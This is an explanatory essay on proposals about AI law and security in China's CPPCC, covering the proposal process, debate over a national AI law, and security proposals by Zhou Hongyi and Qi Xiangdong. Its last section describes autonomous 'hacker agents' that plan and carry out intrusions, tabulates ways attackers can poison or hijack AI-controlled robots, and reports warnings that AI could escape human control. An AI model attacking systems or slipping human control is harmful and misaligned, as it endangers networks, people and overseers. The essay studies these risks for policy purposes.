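# Proposals on AI law and safety in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference

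## How the CPPCC works and what happens to a proposal

The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC) is China's top political advisory body. Its National Committee has more than 2,000 members, who come from parties, professions, business and other groups, and it meets in full every March in Beijing. The CPPCC cannot pass laws, but its members send the government and the Communist Party several thousand written proposals a year. Some concern artificial intelligence (AI), on topics such as a national AI law, the security of AI systems, deepfakes and jobs. A state or party body has to answer each proposal that the CPPCC accepts. The proposals and answers are a partial public record of what well-placed people in China have asked the state to do about AI and how officials replied.

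The first session of the CPPCC, in September 1949, acted in place of a parliament and declared the founding of the People's Republic. The CPPCC has been an advisory body since the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, first met in 1954. The *Charter of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference* (2024), whose English text includes revisions through 2018, gives it three functions: consultation on major policies before and during their implementation, "democratic oversight" through comment and criticism, and deliberation on public affairs through surveys, reports and proposals.

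Before each five-year term, the leaders of the outgoing CPPCC National Committee review the list of organisations, seats and candidates, and its Standing Committee settles the list "through consultation", without a public election. Seats are divided among sectors, which include the Communist Party, the democratic parties (eight small legal parties that accept the Communist Party's leadership), people without a party, ethnic minorities, and residents of Hong Kong and Macao. Every member must uphold the Communist Party's leadership. Article 35 of the charter forbids members to use their seats for their own interests or those of people close to them. This rule has some bearing on AI, because entrepreneurs with a stake in the industry also advise on how to regulate it. Provinces, cities and many counties also have CPPCC committees, whose members make proposals to the local government.

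The NPC, by contrast, makes law, and its deputies can propose statutes. An NPC committee reviews each proposed statute along with the views of the relevant ministries. NPC Observer's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* describes a typical case, in which deputies asked for a cut in the top income tax rate of 45%. The finance ministry and the tax administration defended the rate, and the committee did not seem to disagree. Deputies also send in "suggestions", the nearest NPC equivalent of a CPPCC proposal. They made 9,160 in 2025, which went to 211 organisations for an answer, according to China Daily's *Lawmakers' thousands of proposals receive responses* (2025).

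Readers of the English-language press confuse the two bodies partly because headlines like that one use "proposals" for deputies' suggestions. The annual meetings, which the Chinese press calls the Two Sessions, also overlap, and CPPCC members sit in on the NPC's meeting without a vote. Reporters often quote both groups in one article, as in China Daily's *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (2025), where deputies and members both warn that AI needs more regulation. Government procedures for the two kinds of document are also similar. The Beijing Municipal Government (2014) issued a single set of rules for both, with a separate definition for each. A report that "lawmakers" want an AI law may therefore be based on the words of a CPPCC member, who has no power to introduce one.

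### From submission to reply

Members' remarks become a proposal only when they write them up and formally submit them, as CGTN's *99.9% handled* (2025) explains. Much of what the press reports each March has not reached that stage. In March 2026, Xu Kun, a member and president of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, warned that AI could make students intellectually lazy, but Xinhua's *CPPCC member warns against 'intellectual laziness' as AI reshapes education* (2026) describes this as a comment to reporters on the sidelines. Other members announce proposals in interviews before submitting them, so the coverage appears before any review.

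Written statements can also be mistaken for proposals. In May 2026 the Shaanxi branch of the Revolutionary Committee of the Kuomintang, one of the democratic parties, called for tiers of liability for AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using software tools with limited supervision. It complained that when an agent causes harm, nobody takes responsibility or compensates the victim. The text, in *Gejie Daobao*'s *Fully Implement "AI Plus"* (2026), looks much like a proposal, but it was a contribution to a provincial consultative meeting, so the duty to reply to filed proposals does not cover it.

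Groups as well as individual members may submit proposals. The Guizhou CPPCC's *Regulations on Proposal Work* (2024), a provincial text based partly on the national regulations, allows proposals from parties, people's organisations, the CPPCC's special committees, its sectors and, during the annual session, small groups of members. The National Committee revised its own regulations in August 2025. In the CPPCC National Committee's *2025 highlights* (2026), the stages run from submission and review through referral, supervision and feedback to "outcome transformation", which includes reworking good proposals as briefings on public opinion. The whole process is now online.

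The session of March 2026 shows the numbers involved. By the deadline of 8 p.m. on 5 March, the CPPCC had received 5,865 proposals. In its *Report on the Examination of Proposals* (2026), the Committee on Proposals, which runs the process, accounted for all of them:

| Outcome of review, March 2026 | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Filed, and so sent to a responsible body for a reply | 5,005 |
| Merged with a similar proposal | 451 |
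| Turned into comments and suggestions | 409 |
| Total received | 5,865 |

The committee filed about 85% of the proposals separately and reported no outright rejections. Merging similar proposals spares ministries from answering the same request several times. The committee reviews late proposals during the year.

The review still filters proposals, because members know what the committee looks for. In an article posted by Beijing Jiaotong University, Yang Bing, director of the committee's office, said that review should ensure that filed proposals are sound, command consensus and can be put into practice. The committee also publishes suggested topics and briefs members on matters of concern before they write. A proposal that conflicts with agreed policy would struggle to meet the consensus requirement.

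Of the 5,005 filed proposals, 4,502 came from individual members and 503 were collective, meaning submitted by an organisation or group. In the 2025 cycle, the democratic parties' central committees and the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, a business association, submitted 347 of the 483 collective proposals.

These totals do not include a separate count of AI proposals. The committee sorts filed proposals into five broad fields. In 2026 the largest was the economy, with 2,103 proposals, followed by social matters, with 1,334. A proposal on chatbots in schools would fall under a different field from one on computing power, and neither would be labelled as AI. Claims about how fast the number of AI proposals is growing therefore rely on press coverage and on what members choose to announce.

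After the session closes, the committee sends each filed proposal to a responsible body. In 2025, Shi Taifeng, a member of the party's Political Bureau, chaired a meeting on handling the proposals about two weeks after the session, according to Xinhua's *Meeting on handling proposals from annual session of CPPCC National Committee* (2025). Departments of the State Council, China's cabinet, handled 4,868 proposals that year, or 97.3% of the total, according to CGTN's *SCIO briefing on handling of NPC deputies' suggestions and CPPCC proposals* (2026).

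The responsible body must reply to a proposal whether or not it adopts the idea. The CPPCC's chairman, Wang Huning, said in both 2025 and 2026 that 99.9% of filed proposals had been handled, a figure that includes proposals that were refused. Members can pursue a proposal in person because the Committee on Proposals organises visits to ministries and takes part in their "face-to-face" forums, but they cannot compel a different reply. The National Committee's Standing Committee, in its March 2026 report on proposal work, describes proposals as consultative suggestions by nature.

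The National Committee selected 76 "key proposals" in 2025, about 1.5% of those filed, and its leaders and special committees followed up on them. Tianhe, a district of Guangzhou, also picks 10 to 12 key proposals a year under its CPPCC's *Interim Measures on Key Proposals* (2022). It asks the district's party secretary to oversee one or two of them and the head of its government to oversee another one or two. A proposal can qualify by addressing the "central work" of the local party committee and government, so the ones these officials oversee may already match their priorities.

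The CPPCC also names 100 outstanding proposals a year, considering recommendations from the bodies that had to answer them. On the 2025 list, 46 had also been key proposals and 32 were collective (CPPCC National Committee, 2026). Collective proposals made up under a tenth of those filed that year, so their share of the list was more than three times their share of filings. An AI proposal from a democratic party's central committee probably has better prospects than the same text from a single member.

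### What "adopted" means

A letter from Shanghai shows the kind of reply a member receives. Tong Lin, a member of the city's CPPCC, had proposed using AI to teach businesses about the law. The Shanghai Justice Bureau answered on 13 May in its *Reply to Proposal No. 0440* (2025), which marked the result at the top of the page as "resolved or adopted".

The bureau confirms that it has received the proposal and names two city commissions among the bodies it consulted. It then lists what Shanghai already does: a digital human that explains the law, automated answers on an official WeChat account, legal comics that one district makes with generative AI, and short videos that another district targets by algorithm. The bureau then undertakes to explore the use of AI in government advice to companies, develop the existing programme further, and improve coordination between departments, including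 support for universities and firms that build language models for legal education. The letter contains no budget, deadline or new rule. It ends by thanking Tong and inviting more suggestions, and copies go to the city government's general office and the CPPCC's proposals committee.

"Adopted" here means that the bureau agrees with the direction of the request, not that it changed its plans because of it. Most of the evidence in the letter concerns things Shanghai had done before Tong wrote. The Jiading District Education Bureau was more direct in its *Reply to Proposal No. 25-143* (2025), on AI in schools. It marked the proposal "fully adopted" and told the member that one of his main suggestions closely matched the district's current arrangements, citing a plan for 2025–2027 and network upgrades it had organised at 35 schools in 2024.

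Replies to democratic parties follow the same pattern. The Shantou branch of the China Association for Promoting Democracy proposed that the city, in Guangdong province, use AI to strengthen its local products. *Reply to Proposal No. 20260252* (2026), from the Shantou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology, goes through the proposal heading by heading and lists achievements under each, including an AI toy innovation centre and 5 million yuan a year that a development zone had set aside for AI toys. Safety is the last of three items under the first heading. The bureau says it sorts industrial data by type and sensitivity, presses larger firms to register their data security arrangements, and is gradually building up rules on data supervision. This is a commitment of a sort, but it covers only the data that factories hold, and the bureau offered nothing on how the AI products themselves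 behave.

These letters are local, and a ministry may write more carefully to a member of the National Committee, but the letters are still a reason to treat the national totals with caution. The State Council reported that, for 2025, its departments had adopted more than 4,900 suggestions from deputies and members and introduced over 2,200 related measures. The figures combine the NPC with the CPPCC, so the CPPCC's share is unknown. If ministries use "adopted" as Shanghai and Jiading do, some of the 4,900 suggestions were already policy when they were submitted.

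### Consultative meetings

Members can also reach ministries through biweekly consultative meetings, where a selected group discusses one subject with the officials responsible for it. The current National Committee held its 48th such meeting on 31 July 2026 to discuss AI Plus, the state programme to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. The National Committee's official account is *CPPCC members discuss advancing 'AI Plus' initiative* (2026).

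Wang Huning, who sits on the Standing Committee of the Political Bureau, the party's top leadership group, chaired the meeting. Twelve members spoke, and few people who write proposals get to address officials of that rank. Officials from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning body) briefed the members on their work and consulted with them.

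Wang asked members to focus on independent innovation, the use of AI across industries, and preventing risks from AI development. The twelve agreed on the need to balance development and security, improve regulation, monitor risks regularly and give early warning, and "safeguard the bottom line of AI security". They also called for international cooperation on AI governance. The account does not link any remark to a named member, and it does not mention a specific danger or a comprehensive AI law. The three ministries that gave briefings work mainly on planning, research and industry. The account does not mention the Cyberspace Administration of China, which has led the country's rule-making on generative AI.

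The CPPCC sets its topics in an annual plan, but the party's central leadership decides the overall policy for consultation under the Communist Party Central Committee's *Regulations on Political Consultation* (2022). Earlier meetings reflect the leadership's role, as the agenda has followed the state's industrial programme apart from a meeting on AI ethics and law in December 2020. Members have raised safety within that programme. In April 2018, under the previous chairman, Wang Yang, members discussed AI strategy and the growth of the industry with officials from the planning commission, the science ministry and other bodies, according to Xinhua's *Top political advisor asks for improvements to consultation sessions* (2018). The topic in April 2024 was the use of AI in modern industry, and the members' suggestions reported in Xinhua's *CPPCC members discuss AI application* (2024) concern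 research, applications and industrial models but do not mention risk.

### Advice, loyalty and publicity

Political scientists mainly see the CPPCC as a source of expert advice, a way to bind elites to the party, or a venue for publicity.

Chen Zhouwang and Zhao Wenjie of Fudan University make the case for proposals as advice in *Governance through Consultation* (2021). They studied proposals that the Shanghai CPPCC had posted on its website between 2012 and 2020 and concluded that proposals help at each stage of policy: they gather opinion at the start, identify precise remedies while officials draft a measure, and bring people into consultation while officials carry it out. They also found that quality varied considerably between policy areas, and that the members who submitted the most proposals did not necessarily write the best ones. The CPPCC itself chose which proposals to post, so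 the sample probably makes the institution look better than it is.

National figures give some support to the advisory reading. CGTN's *CPPCC handled 99.9% of 5,061 registered proposals in 2025* (2026) reports that officials gave feedback or instructions on members' policy proposals and advisory messages 1,057 times in 2025. In its report on that year's work, the CPPCC said departments had taken up proposals on school bullying when they drafted or revised the relevant laws. Its claim about AI was weaker. It said that proposals on integrating AI into the economy, together with others on biomanufacturing and nuclear technology, had provided "important reference" for industrial policy, but it did not claim that they had led to any AI regulation.

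The best evidence for the view that the CPPCC exists to bind elites is in its own rules. The charter obliges members to carry out CPPCC resolutions even where they disagree, although they may voice reservations, and it provides for records of how each member performs. The political resolution of March 2026 calls for closer contact with intellectuals outside the party, private business people and "new social strata", groups that include AI researchers and founders of technology companies. At the July meeting, Wang asked the scientists and entrepreneurs among the members to do more for AI Plus. These texts show what the party wants from the CPPCC, but they are much weaker evidence that a seat makes anyone more loyal, since the party chooses people who already accept its leadership.

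Official wording also supports the publicity reading. The same resolution asks the CPPCC to do more to publicise policy, clear up doubts and strengthen confidence. In 2025 the CPPCC published over 2,000 summaries of proposals and more than 80 "proposal stories" about cases in which a proposal had made a difference. Anyone tracing the influence of AI proposals will therefore most easily find cases that the CPPCC selected as successes.

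## The call for a national AI law

CPPCC members discussed AI as an ethical issue before they asked for legislation. In March 2019 Robin Li (Li Yanhong), chairman of the search and AI company Baidu and then a National Committee member, told a plenary meeting that people worried about whether AI was safe and controllable, whether machines would replace them, and how to define the responsibilities of humans and machines. According to China Daily's *AI ethics to come into focus as technology develops* (2019), he wanted government departments to bring together experts, AI companies, industrial users and the public to work out principles on security, privacy and fairness. He wanted guidelines to follow, and leading companies to set an example by building the principles into their products.

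Li did not ask for a statute. The State Council's 2017 AI development plan already covered part of what he wanted, setting 2020 as the year for ethical standards in some fields. He said leading companies should set the example in areas including information recommendation and autonomous driving, both of which Baidu worked in.

### The 2020 inquiry

From 13 to 18 September 2020, members of the CPPCC's Committee on Social and Legal Affairs visited Anhui and Jiangsu provinces to study the ethical and legal problems of AI. Two vice-chairmen of the National Committee, Chen Xiaoguang and Wang Yongqing, led the visits. China Daily's *Wang Yongqing leads survey team on AI-related legal, ethical issues in Jiangsu* (2020) reports that Wang's group met more than 100 entrepreneurs, researchers and academics from 19 companies and from institutes and universities in three cities. Wang praised Jiangsu's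 progress in AI and asked for risk assessments and more self-discipline among companies.

Tan Jianfeng, a member who works in network security, was the most critical of current practice. He opposed using a face or other biometric data as the only proof of identity. In China Daily's *Committee on Social and Legal Affairs explores AI-related ethical and legal issues* (2020), he argues that nobody can guarantee such data won't be abused, and that a central database filled over an insecure network puts society at risk if attackers get in. He wanted biometric data kept off cloud platforms because he believed no platform is completely secure, and he advised people to use such data as little as possible. He had made a similar appeal at the Two Sessions that year.

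Other members wanted the state to have a larger role in managing data. Wang Pengfei said that the key questions about data could not be left to companies. Chen Zhimin, a deputy chairman of the committee, complained about large illegal sales of data. He held that the state has sovereignty over data such as faces and that companies may use it, but that in practice whoever collects the data monopolises it. Chen's idea would not have answered Tan's objection, because attackers can break into a state database too.

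The members also visited carmakers and discussed who should be responsible for a machine's decision. People who rely on AI may not notice that it has decided something for them. Some members thought designers, producers, distributors and users could all be liable, and that the systems' complexity would make it hard to decide which of them was liable after an accident. China Daily reported no agreement on how to decide this.

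Opinions on legislation varied. Lyu Zhongmei, the committee's resident vice-chairwoman, wanted some rules on data security and privacy immediately. Zhang Dafang favoured ethics committees inside companies. Zhao Zhiyun, who directed an AI research centre under the science ministry, thought legislation should set basic, broad criteria and that the industry badly lacked self-discipline. Wei Qingsong advised caution about any comprehensive law on AI. He wanted lawmakers to think through the boundary between public and private rights, and warned that rigid laws passed too early would stifle innovation. The members agreed that AI at the time had no autonomy and only extended human abilities, an assumption that made waiting to legislate look safer than it does now that AI agents exist.

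The inquiry led up to the consultative meeting of 23 December 2020, where eleven members spoke and nearly 60 more submitted views online. According to Xinhua's *China's political advisors discuss AI ethical rules, laws* (2020), they asked for laws on face recognition, speech synthesis and autonomous driving. They also wanted research on property rights in data, stronger duties on companies to protect personal information, and international rules on AI ethics. Wang Yang, then the CPPCC's chairman, called for an AI management framework suited to China's conditions. Members had moved from ethics to law, but they requested a separate law for each use, which was closer to Wei's position than to a call for a single AI statute.

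China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in 2021, addressed some of the privacy concerns, but it did not originate with the inquiry. Scholars had produced a draft in 2005 at the request of a government office, and officials resumed the work in the late 2010s after it had stalled for years, according to *Forum* (2023) from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

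### Calls after ChatGPT and DeepSeek

In May 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became popular worldwide, the State Council announced that it would work toward an AI law. That August, a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led by Zhou Hui published a model text for such a law. Its main tool was a "negative list" of kinds of AI that no one could develop or release without first getting a government permit. Foundation models, which developers train on large amounts of data for many uses, would need a yearly "social responsibility report" from an independent body made up mainly of outsiders. The text also required people to keep control of AI through oversight and technical means, even when the AI operates autonomously.

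Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, pointed out in the DigiChina forum that the scholars had not explained how regulators would draw up the list. They had settled on sorting AI by risk but had not specified which systems were risky. The State Council again included a draft AI law in its legislative plan for 2024, but in its 2025 plan it no longer listed the law by name and promised more generally to advance legislation for the "healthy development" of AI.

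In March 2025, Lü Hongbing, a CPPCC member and supervisor general of the All-China Lawyers Association, proposed that the State Council issue administrative regulations on generative AI while the longer work on legislation continued. The Chinese company DeepSeek had drawn worldwide attention with a new model weeks earlier. Administrative regulations rank below the laws of the NPC and its Standing Committee and one level above the rules of individual ministries and agencies. China's existing rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, are at the ministry level.

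His reasons came partly from legal practice. In Global Times' *It's imperative to ramp up generative AI legislation to support tech innovation* (2025), he describes a family who questioned whether a former employer could make AI videos of their dead relative, and fraudsters who used the generated faces and voices of "old classmates". He also worried about chatbots that hold violent or sexually suggestive conversations with minors. By then, nearly 200 large models were registered for public use in China, with more than 600 million registered users. Lü thought the technology was changing too unpredictably for traditional law-making, so he recommended a "small, fast, and agile" approach limited to one field.

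Lü's proposed regulations would set out the rights and duties of developers, service providers, users, regulators and the public. Developers would have to filter and classify their training data, remove inappropriate content from existing models by erasing data or retraining, and have people review flagged material. They would also pay royalties for commercial use of copyrighted works. Lü put "socialist core values" at the centre of the regulations, so the same rules would cover harm to the public and politically unacceptable content. In the interview, he did not name a lead regulator or propose tiers of risk, and he said little about how companies should explain their algorithms.

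The calls made in 2026 were more general. Miao Wei, a former industry minister on the CPPCC's Standing Committee, asked for stronger legal and ethical frameworks and for a regulatory "sandbox", in which companies can test products under supervision. Zong Qiang of China Telecom, an NPC deputy rather than a CPPCC member, proposed dedicated legislation against AI-assisted attacks and fraud, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Other NPC deputies, who have the right to propose statutes, have repeatedly submitted bills for a full AI law, but NPC Observer found no meaningful news on these bills in the NPC committees' reports for 2025.

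### One statute or separate rules

Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, makes the best-developed argument for delay in Legal Daily's *Put Encouraging Innovation and Supporting Development First* (2026). He describes China's path as legislating field by field to solve concrete problems, then passing a unified AI law when conditions are ripe. He says industries use AI in very different ways, so rules for a single field can be precise, while a law covering everything may contain only empty principles. In his view, short, quick rules have worked so far, and court cases, local laws and experiments will supply examples for the national law.

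Ministries have reasoned in the same way about other new industries. In 2025 deputies asked for a law on the "low-altitude economy", meaning drones and other low-flying aircraft. The regulators agreed in principle, but said the industry was still in transition and preferred lower-level rules for "areas of urgent practical need", according to NPC Observer.

Autonomous driving shows both the strength and the weakness of Zhi's argument. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which had its first reading in August 2026, makes the manufacturer or importer responsible for handling a traffic violation that occurs while a car is driving itself. A general AI law would probably not go into such detail. But members had raised liability for driving decisions nearly six years earlier. Ministries can issue rules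 quickly, but regulating each use of AI separately is slow when it requires changing a statute, and a rule for cars does not help someone harmed by a medical system or an AI agent.

Zhi says that the right time for a comprehensive law depends on how well lawmakers understand AI's development, its uses in industry, and the existing rules. He doesn't say how to judge when they understand enough, so the law could be postponed indefinitely as the technology keeps changing. The history of the privacy law gives reasons both to wait and to act sooner. By the time officials returned to the 2005 draft, changes in technology and law had made it unsuitable. But China also went without a dedicated privacy law for some sixteen years after that draft.

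Supporters of a single law cite problems in the courts. *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026) cites experts who said that the lack of a unified framework was hampering efforts to deal with a growing number of disputes. The article's main example is weak support for this claim, because a Hangzhou court applied an existing legal test for dismissals when it ruled for a worker whose employer had dismissed him after saying that AI could replace him. Judges can often extend older laws to new cases of this kind. They have more trouble when several companies have contributed to a harm and no law divides the responsibility, a problem that the Kuomintang committee in Shaanxi also raised about AI agents.

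Local legislatures have started to fill some of the gaps. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed AI laws in 2022. In 2026, Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi, Xiamen and Guangzhou had drafts before their legislatures, while Guangdong and Hangzhou had released drafts for public comment. Outlook Weekly's *Local AI Legislation Explores the Way* (2026) describes a shared pattern in which high-risk uses of AI need an advance assessment and a system of risk warnings. For medium- and low-risk uses, the provider discloses information beforehand and the authorities step in afterwards. The drafts also gather existing national requirements, such as security assessments of models, ethics reviews and algorithm registration, into one text.

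These drafts go further on algorithm transparency than Li or Lü did. Jiangsu's would let a person affected by an algorithm's decision in fields such as health care, finance or justice ask the provider for an explanation in plain terms. Hangzhou's would require providers to assess whether their algorithms are fair and explainable, and to tell users about the algorithms' basic principles and limits. A company working in both places would face two sets of duties, and this will get more awkward as more places legislate. People interviewed by Outlook Weekly, including local drafters, wanted a national law to settle the larger questions. They wanted it to state that AI has no legal personality and that humans bear the responsibility, and to divide that responsibility among providers, deployers and users.

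The two camps' proposals overlap. Zhi wants the state, within three to five years, to clarify liability and give higher legal rank to the rules on algorithm registration, transparency and security assessment. Lü's administrative regulations would do some of this for generative AI. Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, told Legal Daily in the same interview that AI legislation should concentrate on a framework that sets out the values everyone in the industry must respect and who has the power to decide each kind of question. Such a law could be short and fairly general but still have substance, because ministries would still write the detailed rules. It would also address the choice of regulator, which members' calls have mostly not covered.

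### From the Cybersecurity Law to the plans of May 2026

The legislature took a small first step in October 2025, when the NPC Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and security supervision. Zhi calls the new provisions a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI. They give the government a mandate but do not specify what developers must test or who is liable when a system causes harm.

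At the Two Sessions of March 2026, justice minister He Rong promised faster work on AI legislation, but the NPC Standing Committee promised only to strengthen "legislative research" on AI. Its wording was almost the same as a year before, except that AI now had its own sentence. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* concluded that a comprehensive law did not seem imminent and expected further additions to existing laws, like those made to the Cybersecurity Law. It said the detailed legislative plans due in the following months would be a better guide.

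The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee both published their plans on 11 May. The State Council promised to speed up both "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI and separate laws for data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, network and supply-chain security, and important uses of AI. Its plan was clearly more specific than the 2025 one, although the 2023 and 2024 plans had already mentioned a draft AI law.

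The NPC Standing Committee was more cautious. It listed AI legislation among its projects for preparatory review, a category for bills that are not ready for a reading. According to the wording quoted in Legal Daily, "relevant parties" are to research and draft the legislation promptly, and the Standing Committee will schedule a review "as circumstances allow". The listing gives officials a recognised project to work on, but does not specify who must write the draft or when it is due. The Standing Committee can take up a bill during the year if one is ready, but does not have to consider one.

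The May plans therefore made an eventual comprehensive law more likely, but gave little reason to doubt the analysts' view that it was not imminent. Later statements were consistent with the State Council's position. On 31 July, Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, said that China would speed up the legislative process for the AI law, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *NDRC to Speed Up AI Law* (2026). ITHome's report on the same press conference added that he promised systems to monitor AI risks, give early warning and respond to emergencies. In October, scholars at Zhejiang University published their own suggested draft.

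On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the commission's innovation and high-technology department, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation, alongside separate laws for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) noted that China still had no unified national AI law. The state planning body keeps making these announcements, which suggests that the law will promote the industry as well as restrain it. Zhi wants support for innovation to come first.

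The NPC Standing Committee met that same week, from 2 to 6 November. Its proposed agenda, which Xinhua published in October, included bills on finance, water and cross-border corruption, and amendments to 15 laws, but no AI law. The only item specifically about AI was the ratification of an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. On 4 November, senior legislators reviewed a draft decision to approve the agreement, according to Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026).

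## Proposals on AI security, loss of control and computing power

With no national AI law close, CPPCC members who worry about AI security mostly ask ministries for measures that don't require a law, such as testing standards, emergency plans and support for security companies. Two of the most persistent members run such companies. Zhou Hongyi founded 360 Security Group, and Qi Xiangdong chairs Qi-Anxin. Qi was also a founder of 360 and became its chief executive in 2005, then set up Qi-Anxin in 2014, according to China Daily's *AI pioneer proposes enhanced data security measures* (2025).

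### Zhou Hongyi's proposals, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Zhou mainly wanted China to catch up. He suggested pairing large technology companies with leading research institutes to create a Chinese "Microsoft + OpenAI", and setting up several long-term national open-source projects for large models. He also wanted provinces, cities, counties and industrial parks to include "digital security service centres" in their development plans. 360 had already developed such centres and used them to supply security as online software. Zhou told China Securities Journal, in *Large AI Models Need Industry and Research to Innovate Together* (2023), that the centres would enlarge the market for digital security.

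A year later, he called for security standards for large models and for evaluations to stop people misusing them, according to China Daily's *CPPCC member urges focus on AI security* (2024). He warned that criminals could use deepfakes for fraud and that AI could become a weapon against a country's political and national security systems. The published summary doesn't specify what a model must do to pass an evaluation or who would run it. He also wanted the government to encourage companies to develop both security and AI capabilities, according to China Daily's *Biz leaders offer thoughts on China's future at two sessions* (2024), and 360 was already developing both.

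China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025) reports that in March 2025, soon after DeepSeek's success, Zhou asked regulators to tolerate "hallucinations", the fluent but false statements that language models make, and to let companies correct ordinary mistakes before facing penalties. He considered hallucination part of what makes a model intelligent, since the same tendency can suggest new drug molecules. But in Global Times' *‘Using AI to secure AI’ in large language model applications* (2025), he also said that such errors could pose security risks in policymaking and legal interpretation. A laboratory will usually catch a bad guess about a molecule, but a wrong reading of the law may reach the person it harms. Zhou did not supply the rules for each use that his distinction between minor and serious errors needs.

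Zhou's 2026 plan covered the whole industry. Its "six forces", listed in China Daily's *Framework for AI expansion mooted* (2026), are electricity, computing power, intelligence, talent, security and productivity. Electricity and computing power run AI agents, which adapt a general model to specialized tasks. People who understand both AI and the business direct the agents, and security systems protect them, which should raise productivity. Zhou wanted government departments to lead in building public platforms where small companies could develop agents cheaply.

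The computing proposal concerned inference, which means running a trained model. According to Lv and Zhu's *Chinese Tech Execs Propose Policies to Promote AI Use, Inference Computing Power*, Zhou asked for national coordination of inference capacity with regional adjustments, fast computing clusters near industrial areas, and Chinese chips designed for inference. Agents need much more inference than chatbots because they call a model repeatedly during a task. In April Zhou predicted that they could raise consumption of tokens, the units of text a model processes, by tens of times or even a hundred. Huanqiu's *Zhou Hongyi on AI Risks* (2026) also reports his prediction that China will have around ten billion agents within three to five years. Zhou has a business interest in agents, but the direction of this forecast is plausible.

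### "Hacker agents"

In March 2026, Zhou warned mainly about "hacker agents", which he said had changed cyber conflict from people against people to people against machines. In Economic Daily's *Building a Security Line for the Development of AI Agents* (2026), Wu Hequan, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, described how this could work. An agent surveys a target, plans a route in and carries out the attack. Several agents can share what they learn, try different entrances at once and adjust their methods after each attempt, so defenders who respond to one alarm at a time fall behind.

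Zhou proposes using AI to counter AI. Companies skilled in both security and AI would build security agents that handle software flaws and trace attacks to their source. Operators of critical information infrastructure and industrial networks would be the first to deploy them, and the state would support the companies that make them.

Part of the warning has proved correct. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. But the centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all it had seen. These findings support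 Zhou's point about speed but weaken his case for a new class of product. They also show a drawback of the open-source projects he proposed in 2023, since attackers can use open models too.

People who don't sell security products have given similar warnings. In April 2026, AI scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao signed a statement in London on AI-driven attacks. They warned that, on current trends, groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year (Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, *Preventing AI-Driven Attacks from Causing Widespread Harm*, 2026).

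Zhou went further at a security conference that he chairs, where he called Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, a "cyber nuclear weapon" and then pitched his company's own solution, according to Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026). He said that automated methods had made finding software flaws a hundred times faster, at less than a thousandth of the cost. The research group Epoch AI was more cautious in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them, the task Zhou's figures describe.

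### Qi Xiangdong's guardrails

Qi was more sceptical of automated defence at first. In 2023 he preferred "human + machine" to defeating AI with AI, because he saw network security as a contest between people, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*. By March 2026 he had made using AI against AI one of three parts of the "safety guardrails" scheme he set out in China Electronics News' *Setting "Safety Guardrails" for AI in Advance Is Very Necessary* (2026).

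First, he wants companies to build security into every stage of an AI system's life, with several layers of defence, instead of adding it at the end. Next, the rules should set clear red lines, make companies responsible for security, and tighten control over what a system may access and what content it produces. Finally, AI-based defence should keep security ahead of the threats.

Qi also described how attackers could reach robots and other machines that AI controls:

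| Layer | What can go wrong | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Poisoned data, contaminated databases, hallucinations, faults in the software framework | The machine misjudges its situation |
| Execution | Weak points in devices, cloud platforms, software connections and the supply chain | The machine moves dangerously or follows forbidden instructions |
| Physical | Someone nearby hijacks its signals or installs a program | An outsider takes control |

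The scheme is useful because protecting one layer leaves the others open. A company can secure its cloud service and still lose a delivery robot to someone standing next to it. But hallucinations and software faults can occur without an attacker, so a manufacturer also has to test how the machine behaves when nobody is interfering with it. Qi concentrates on attacks, recommending dedicated protection for robots, continuous monitoring and control of data, and practical skill in detecting and blocking intruders. Qi-Anxin already offered a defence system for robots and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses.

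*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* paraphrases Qi's most serious warning, that AI with "superhuman" capabilities and permissions could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The strongest part of Qi's argument is the connection he makes between loss of control and permissions, because a very capable system can do less harm if it cannot move money, change its own settings or reach the internet. Limits on access would help even if his fears about superhuman ability proved exaggerated.

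Zhou's 2025 warning that attacks on agents could stop production lines also applies to security agents. A security agent needs wide permissions to isolate machines and block traffic, so one that malfunctions or is taken over by an attacker could shut down the network it protects. Security agents therefore need the same restrictions and outside tests as other agents, and probably a person who can switch them off. Qi's red lines would allow such conditions, but Zhou's request for state support does not include them.

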